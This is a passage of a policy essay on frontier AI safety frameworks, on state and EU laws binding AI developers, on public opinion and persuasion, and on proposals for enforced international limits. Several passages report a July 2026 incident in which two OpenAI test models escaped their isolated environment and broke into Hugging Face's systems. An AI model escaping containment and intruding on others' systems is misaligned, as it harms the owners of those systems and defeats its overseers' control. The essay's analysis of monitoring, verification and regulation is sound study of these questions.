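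Anthropic replaced the pause with conditional promises. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or strong evidence that all its close competitors can show they have contained the risk. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" pausing. The company has in effect described itself as a demanding conditional cooperator. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold.

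The leading AI developers are roughly in the position of a group in Granovetter's model that never acts because everyone is waiting for everyone else. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause. But these offers depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms they can all verify, and none of the companies has offered to go first. The institute also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, as Axios points out, and its reviewers largely share its worries, but Anthropic's own documents support it on this point.

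### Counting the changes

Zhu traced 710 individual commitments through 12 revisions of safety frameworks and classified every change that mattered. This count is useful because a list of the worst cases could misrepresent the rest. Five of the revisions show how much companies differ.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Newly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version to version 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 |
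| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Across all 12 revisions, companies weakened, removed or moved to another document 230 commitments, which made up 75% of the changes to existing commitments. They strengthened or added 249, of which 173 were new. Because a promise to publish a report does not replace a promise to stop, these counts alone cannot show whether the new commitments make up for the old ones.

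Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. When they published an account of a revision, readers could not have identified 70% of the weakened commitments from it, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes, since the people who write such summaries may just be proud of what is new. The exact percentages are uncertain because versions of Anthropic's model Claude did much of the classifying and no second person checked it independently, though other Claude models gave similar results on a sample.

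### Restraint that cost something

Some developers have nevertheless accepted burdens to keep their commitments. Anthropic says that its safety policy prompted it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy.

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice after an accident in July 2026, when two models it was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It also added monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In November, OpenAI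 reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. Its rivals kept working in the meantime, so OpenAI showed more restraint than a theory of pure competition would predict.

OpenAI may have paused for reasons other than a promise. The break-in showed the company that it was itself exposed, which gave it a self-interested reason to act. It also faced possible penalties. The state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent two weeks before the announcement, warned that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. OpenAI also chose how long the pause would last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework just as its models were approaching the limits in it. A Google DeepMind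 employee quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* thought that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and doubted that xAI ever would.

### From promises to law

California was the first American state to turn these promises into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days (McGuireWoods, 2025). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

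New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require independent audits of large developers, with annual audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

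The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a Code of Practice followed in 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply. Signatories of the code must reassess their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a list of changes. The penalties are much heavier than the American ones. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

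California's law punishes a developer for breaking a framework that the developer wrote and may rewrite. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes this as a very low floor, since a company need only choose a plan, be honest about it and follow it until it changes the plan. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly objects that the law requires companies to disclose their intentions but does not verify what they do.

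A law that fines developers for breaking their safety pledges can discourage them from making pledges. Suppose a pledge to pause would earn a developer goodwill worth 2, and the developer has a 10% chance of breaking it. If the only penalty is embarrassment, a loss of 5, the expected loss is 0.5 and the pledge is worth making. If the law adds a fine of 20, the expected loss rises to 2.5, and the developer does better not to make the pledge.

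Gallagher thinks Anthropic responded in this way. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Anthropic says it wants to keep that policy focused on the worst dangers and meet its legal obligations in other documents. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Illinois's audits will provide some of the detection that California's law lacks, but an auditor can only check a company against the commitments it has made.

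### Has conduct changed since?

American and European laws have changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued fuller frameworks as the laws' deadlines approached. Meta's 57 new commitments date from this period.

There is less evidence about what the companies do. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said it was too early to tell how the new requirements would affect practice. Large changes were perhaps unlikely, because California's law mostly required what the leading companies already did. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University made this point before the law took effect, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025).

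Zhu examined whether developers' accounts of their revisions became more complete under SB 53, which obliges them to justify material changes. The accounts failed to identify 60% of the changes that mattered in three revisions finished before 2026, and 67% in five later ones. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. Eight revisions are too few to rule out an effect, but they give no sign of a large one. A company can satisfy the duty by explaining in general terms why it revised a document, without listing which promises it changed.

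Another Californian law, AB 2013, had a similar result. It requires developers to describe the data they use to train their models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted descriptions once the law applied, but some were so general that readers could learn little from them. For example, OpenAI wrote that it also uses synthetic data.

The first alleged breach of SB 53 was the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI at least had to defend its reading of its own framework as a legal matter, which it would not have had to do a year earlier, but it did so only after releasing the model.

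The Hugging Face break-in exposed a larger gap, because it did not trigger any of SB 53's reporting rules. The models were still being tested, and OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. In August it asked California to extend the law to models in training. OpenAI was already paying for stricter monitoring and its rivals might not have been, so it had a reason to want the same rules for everyone. The request also suggests that the company did not expect voluntary restraint to spread through the industry on its own.

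### Did the voluntary codes help or delay the laws?

Those who think that voluntary codes prepared the way for legislation can point to SB 53, which requires every large developer to have the kind of framework that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had invented for themselves. In findings reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the legislature credits the major developers with making such frameworks an industry best practice, but notes that not all of them report enough. Legislators could copy a working model and correct its weaknesses. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, says its policy was meant to encourage rules of this kind. A company that already has a framework also has less reason to oppose a law requiring one, and some reason to want its competitors to bear the same burden.

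The argument that the codes delayed regulation starts with SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024 that would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI and other large technology companies fought it, and Newsom vetoed it four months after companies made their promises in Seoul. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also subpoenaed groups that had campaigned for the bill, including Encode and the Midas Project. The groups called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has complained that some companies now asking for regulation were recently trying to overturn most state AI laws.

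The lobbying record shows that companies resisted binding rules, but they would probably have done so without any voluntary code to point to. The record does not establish that legislators held back because they trusted the codes, so it does not show that the codes caused the delay. The EU adopted its AI Act in the same years, even though companies had made the same promises. The codes' influence on the content of the laws is easier to see. Under SB 1047, the state would have required tests before release, whereas SB 53 lets each developer decide which tests to promise.

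## Winning acceptance of AI safety rules from those who bear the costs

California's law mainly binds developers to plans they write themselves. A stricter rule might ban training any model above a set level of ability until independent testers agreed that its developer could control it. Some groups would lose a great deal under this rule and others almost nothing, so an argument that persuades one group may not persuade another.

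### Who would pay for a strict limit

| Group | Main cost | Main gain | Degree of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the top companies | Lost sales, idle chips | Relief from a race that some of them fear | Social dilemma |
| Investors, and companies that are behind | Expected growth, or the chance to overtake | A lower risk of disaster | Often a loss even if everyone obeys |
| Researchers | Discoveries, and the value of their shares | Time to learn how to control AI | Social dilemma for those who expect danger |
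| Open-weight developers | Their way of releasing models, if the limit covers them | Leaders stop pulling ahead | They want a different rule, or lose outright |
| Workers and users | Better tools, later | Slower job losses, more safety | They want different rules |
| Rival governments | Growth and military advantage | Protection from each other's accidents | Social dilemma, or a loss for the one behind |

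The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that some leaders of frontier developers have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Their investors may disagree. A fund that bought shares at a price that assumes years of rapid growth has a reason to oppose a limit, as the bar owner does to oppose an early closing time, unless it thinks the limit would prevent a disaster that would ruin the fund too.

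Researchers may be easier to persuade, because they disagree largely about facts. *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate about pausing AI among people who mostly thought it dangerous. One participant, David Manheim, concluded that they differed far more in their predictions than in their values. Those who expected researchers to learn to control AI opposed a pause. Nora Belrose, for example, argued that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on. Evidence that changed a researcher's forecast would also change which rule that researcher wanted, but the bar owner would still lose hours whatever the forecast.

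However responsible they are, open-weight developers cannot monitor how people use their models or cut users off, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights and strip out the safeguards. Companies that sell access to a model can do both. A rule that requires such control would therefore end open release for every model it covers. But a limit set well above today's open models would restrict these developers little at first, and might let them catch up with the leaders.

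Workers and users would rarely have to obey a limit on AI training, but they vote for the politicians who would pass it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, imagines driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night. Slower AI development would benefit him but hurt a patient waiting for a drug that AI might help discover.

A government that leads in AI can accept a limit that keeps it ahead, but a rival that accepted the same limit would give up its chance to overtake. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that thinking of AI as a race makes each major power wary of binding limits, because they might restrain it more than its rival.

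### Public support and its price

Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to slow down. In a survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

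Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary rules. The rules differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies ran them, and whether they were national or international. Respondents chose safety-first rules 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, though in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Support for an international rule is therefore weakest in the two countries that most need to agree to it.

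Support for a rule also depends on which alternative pollsters offer. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI, asked 1,007 likely American voters about banning systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

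Most of these voters seem to want some binding rule but prefer one that lets development continue. A campaigner could use the first result to claim that the public wants a ban, and an opponent could use the second to deny it.

Polls about competition with China look just as contradictory. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Yet RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most Americans consider that lead vital. People can hold both views until they have to choose. The Pew Research Center (2026) also found a partisan difference, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thinking it important for their country to lead in AI.

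Losing a national lead is a distant prospect, and people may care more about a few extra dollars on a household bill. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it added $50. The higher bills would come from AI, not from a rule restricting it, but the poll suggests how quickly a small personal cost can change people's answers. A pollster could learn more about support for a safety rule by asking whether people would still back it if it made software more expensive or delayed a cancer drug by five years.

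The support may still be sincere. Americans who had ignored appeals to drive less still approved of compulsory petrol rationing, and people may likewise accept a burden that falls on everyone even if they would not volunteer to bear it alone.

### Which messages move people

Many campaigners for AI rules talk about human extinction, which seems to be one of the least effective ways to get the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which message in each set would be most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and which least likely. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about extinction ranked lowest. The method only compares messages with one another, so it cannot show that any of them increased support for regulation.

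A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes the trial, in which the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. Messages about environmental damage scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses and 14 for extinction. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Jobs may have come first in the American test partly because it included no environmental messages.

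People angry about one harm may not support a rule against another. A family upset by a data centre's water use could be satisfied if the company built it in the next state, where it could train the same model. Campaigners hope that local complaints will lead people to worry about the larger danger. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious tested such a sequence on focus groups, starting with jobs and children, then the Hugging Face break-in, then catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the sequence appealed to men and women on both the left and the right. But focus group reactions are weak evidence of lasting belief, and even weaker evidence that people would make a sacrifice.

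Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured opinion and action separately in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had AI models talk with British adults about petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the larger of two studies, a conversation of a few minutes raised the share who signed by nearly 20 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Presenting facts worked well for changing opinions but, in that study, worked worst for getting signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The conversations seem to have activated existing goodwill, as talk did among cooperative players in the laboratory, and signing a petition is a far smaller sacrifice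 than giving up a business.

The people who would give up the most under AI safety rules have usually heard the arguments about AI risk already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about a book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them. The audience chose to attend and there was no comparison group, but the pattern is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade company leaders by presenting the arguments better.

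### Organised opposition and dissent within companies

Opponents of strict rules have more money. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on American elections) aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that opposes the super PAC. The essay also lists 3,570 registered federal lobbyists working on AI, some of whom presumably favour regulation.

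Only part of this spending works by persuasion. An advertisement may convince voters that a bill would destroy jobs. But a politician who drops the bill for fear of such advertisements at the next election is responding to a threat, and may still think the bill is right.

The most effective argument against a limit may be that China would ignore it. Conditional cooperators who believe that others will not hold back have reason to reject a limit even if they think AI is dangerous. President Donald Trump has used this argument to oppose a slowdown. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials in the previous administration came to believe that very powerful AI might arrive soon and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, and concluded that America had to win. A campaigner who stresses how powerful AI will become may therefore strengthen the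 case for racing, unless the listener also believes that the winner could not control it.

Messages about cooperation have had modest success against this argument. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reported an experiment in which most messages about an arms race hardly changed Americans' preferences, though one reduced support for more military investment in AI by 27%. Campaigners do have one advantage, because AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026).

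Employees can put pressure on their own companies. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

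Dissent is more powerful when nearly everyone joins in. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman had returned. The staff had overruled the body that was supposed to restrain the company. Smaller protests have made it easier to speak out. In 2024, after the terms became public, OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised it.

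### Yudkowsky's case for enforced law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, thinks restraint by individuals or single companies cannot prevent a catastrophe. His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) starts from the claim that nobody knows how to control an AI much more intelligent than people. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure with such a system might kill everyone.

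On this account, the rule therefore fails if a single developer anywhere breaks it, just as the ban on poisoning the lake fails if a single firm does. If only Iceland allowed the necessary data centres, an AI built there could still kill people on the other side of the world.

How much partial restraint helps depends on how likely each developer is to cause the disaster. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of doing so. The total risk is about 40%. If five of them stop for good and nobody replaces them, the risk falls by nearly half, to about 23%, even though one developer would be enough to cause the disaster. If each developer's chance were 90%, five would be almost as certain to cause it as ten. Yudkowsky believes something close to this, and expects that stopping 5% of AI research would only postpone the disaster slightly. Many people who take the danger seriously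 put the risk far lower. *Pause For Thought*, for example, gives about a 20% chance of AI destroying the world.

Yudkowsky also argues that others would replace anyone who stopped. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, its owner would appoint someone else, and if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join competitors. Chips are the scarce resource, and another company would buy any that Google did not. Project Maven fits this pattern. But the argument is weaker for large groups than for individuals, since OpenAI could not quickly have replaced 700 people. Replacement also takes time. Yudkowsky supposes that if the researcher about to make the next advance were lost, someone else would make a different one a few months later. That delay would help if safety researchers could use it, but it would make little difference if they are as far from a solution as Yudkowsky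 thinks.

Yudkowsky concludes that only a universal law backed by force can work. He proposes a treaty that would gather specialised AI chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. He argues that the use of force should be predictable, so that everyone can avoid it by obeying the law. He rejects attacks by individuals on AI companies or their leaders, partly because they would not stop AI and would discredit those who want a treaty.

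Yudkowsky's precedent is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported despite their hostility. It shows that rivals can enforce a limit on others without a world government, though not perfectly, since nine countries now have nuclear weapons. The world has survived that, but if one forbidden AI would be fatal, as Yudkowsky's premises imply, an AI treaty would need stricter enforcement than even the best example has achieved.

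This plan still depends heavily on persuasion to get the law passed. Yudkowsky wants the great powers to convince each other that they fear superhuman AI more than they dislike using force against whoever builds it. As Hume said of an emperor's guards, those who would carry out the threat have to believe in something. An American president who privately doubted the danger would probably not bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, and that country's leaders might guess this. Ordinary people, however, would need little persuading to comply, because hardly anyone plans to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. In this respect the plan fits the evidence from wartime petrol rationing.

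### Stigma, one-sided pauses and global power

Some campaigners expect moral stigma to work faster than any treaty. If people came to regard building frontier AI as shameful, companies would find it harder to recruit, raise money and win political favours, even without new laws. Local protest has been quick. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, community opposition held up more than $156 billion of planned data centres in 2025, though most of the protesters object to noise, water use and power bills.

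Stigma works mainly as social enforcement, and it hurts people most when they care what the critics think. It may lead a thoughtful researcher to resign from a company that publishes its safety tests, while a colleague who despises the campaigners stays. An engineer in a secret military laboratory may never hear from the campaigners.

Opponents of a pause make the same point about voluntary restraint. *Pause For Thought* argues that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey, so a pause without good enforcement would hurt them and leave AI development to others. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause. Belrose extends the argument to national pauses that governments enforce. She expects the least cautious researchers to move to countries without a pause, or to work remotely for laboratories there. This is a strong objection to a national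 rule, but it is also a reason to want an international one.

An international regime would bring dangers of its own, which grow as computing becomes cheaper. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell tenfold each year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years, and inspectors who began with a handful of companies would have to watch thousands. No clear line separates AI from other software, so the regulator might supervise most of the world's computers and hold powers over governments that states have rarely given any international body. Researchers would also find it harder to learn how to control systems that nobody was allowed to build.

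*Pause For Thought* considers a world dictatorship unlikely and expects instead that governments would not sign such a treaty or that it would not work. It suggests that many people dislike AI enough to support a ban now but would stop supporting it if it interfered with their laptops or gaming computers. Belrose fears war between countries that join the agreement and countries that do not. These objections apply more to a lasting regime than to a short one, because a five-year limit would need to cover far fewer machines than a thirty-year one.

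### Compensation, a voice in the rules and verification

Persuasion is one of several ways to win over a government that would lose from a limit on AI. Suppose two governments are considering such a limit, and each expects it to prevent harm worth 10 and cost 4 in lost growth. The government that is behind in AI would also give up a chance to overtake the other, which it values at 8, so it would lose 2 overall.

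| | Gain to the leader | Gain to the government behind |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 6 | −2 |
| The government behind comes to expect harm of 13 | 6 | 1 |
| The leader pays the other 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Each can check that the other complies | 6 | −2 |

Either new evidence of danger or a payment would get the second government to accept the limit. Verification alone would not, because the limit leaves that government worse off even if the leader fully complies. Once both governments gain from the agreement, verification becomes essential, because each may still do better by cheating.

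Workers, smaller countries and perhaps open-weight developers could be compensated. The developers might accept a limit in return for cheap access to supervised computers. Investors as a group could hardly be compensated. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was alone worth $4.5 trillion when Yudkowsky wrote, and few voters would agree to compensate its shareholders in full.

The form of the payment matters too. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both proposed in June 2026 that the American public should own stakes in AI companies. A dividend might console a driver who had lost work to driverless trucks, but it would also give every citizen a reason to want the companies to grow, and so to oppose limits on them. Retraining or a fixed payment would not have that effect. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for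 banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a centre with safety rules and help such as retraining, although the question did not separate the effect of the rules from that of the help.

A share in making the rules costs less and could appeal to researchers, open-weight developers and governments outside the two leading powers. In laboratory experiments, groups kept remarkably well to fines they had chosen themselves. Open-weight developers, for example, might help design a limit that spares small models. But taking part is worth little to a group that expects to lose every vote, and a company with too much influence may write a rule that places no burden on it. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Yet only 27% of Americans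 trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

Verification would help most with conditional cooperators, such as the company leaders who say they would pause if their competitors did. Inspectors could count chips, measure the electricity that data centres use and check what the largest data centres are running. They would have to find a breach before the violator benefited from it. If a secret training run takes four months and inspectors come every six months, they may arrive after the model is finished.

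Some critics doubt that inspectors could ever see enough. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 conversation about the case against a pause, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs who writes as antra points out that AI is useful even to someone who hides it, whereas a nuclear weapon deters only people who know about it. antra also says that much computing power is already untracked, and doubts that a ban on training new models could go unbroken for more than three or four years. Even so, a few years of mutual inspection might be enough for a limit meant to be temporary.

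None of these measures would persuade governments or investors who expect to come out ahead and do not believe in the danger. Events may do more than campaigners to change their minds. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes how the mood among AI researchers changed after the Hugging Face break-in. Rival governments could seek similar evidence deliberately by agreeing in advance on a test of whether developers can control their models, running it together, and publishing the result whatever it was.
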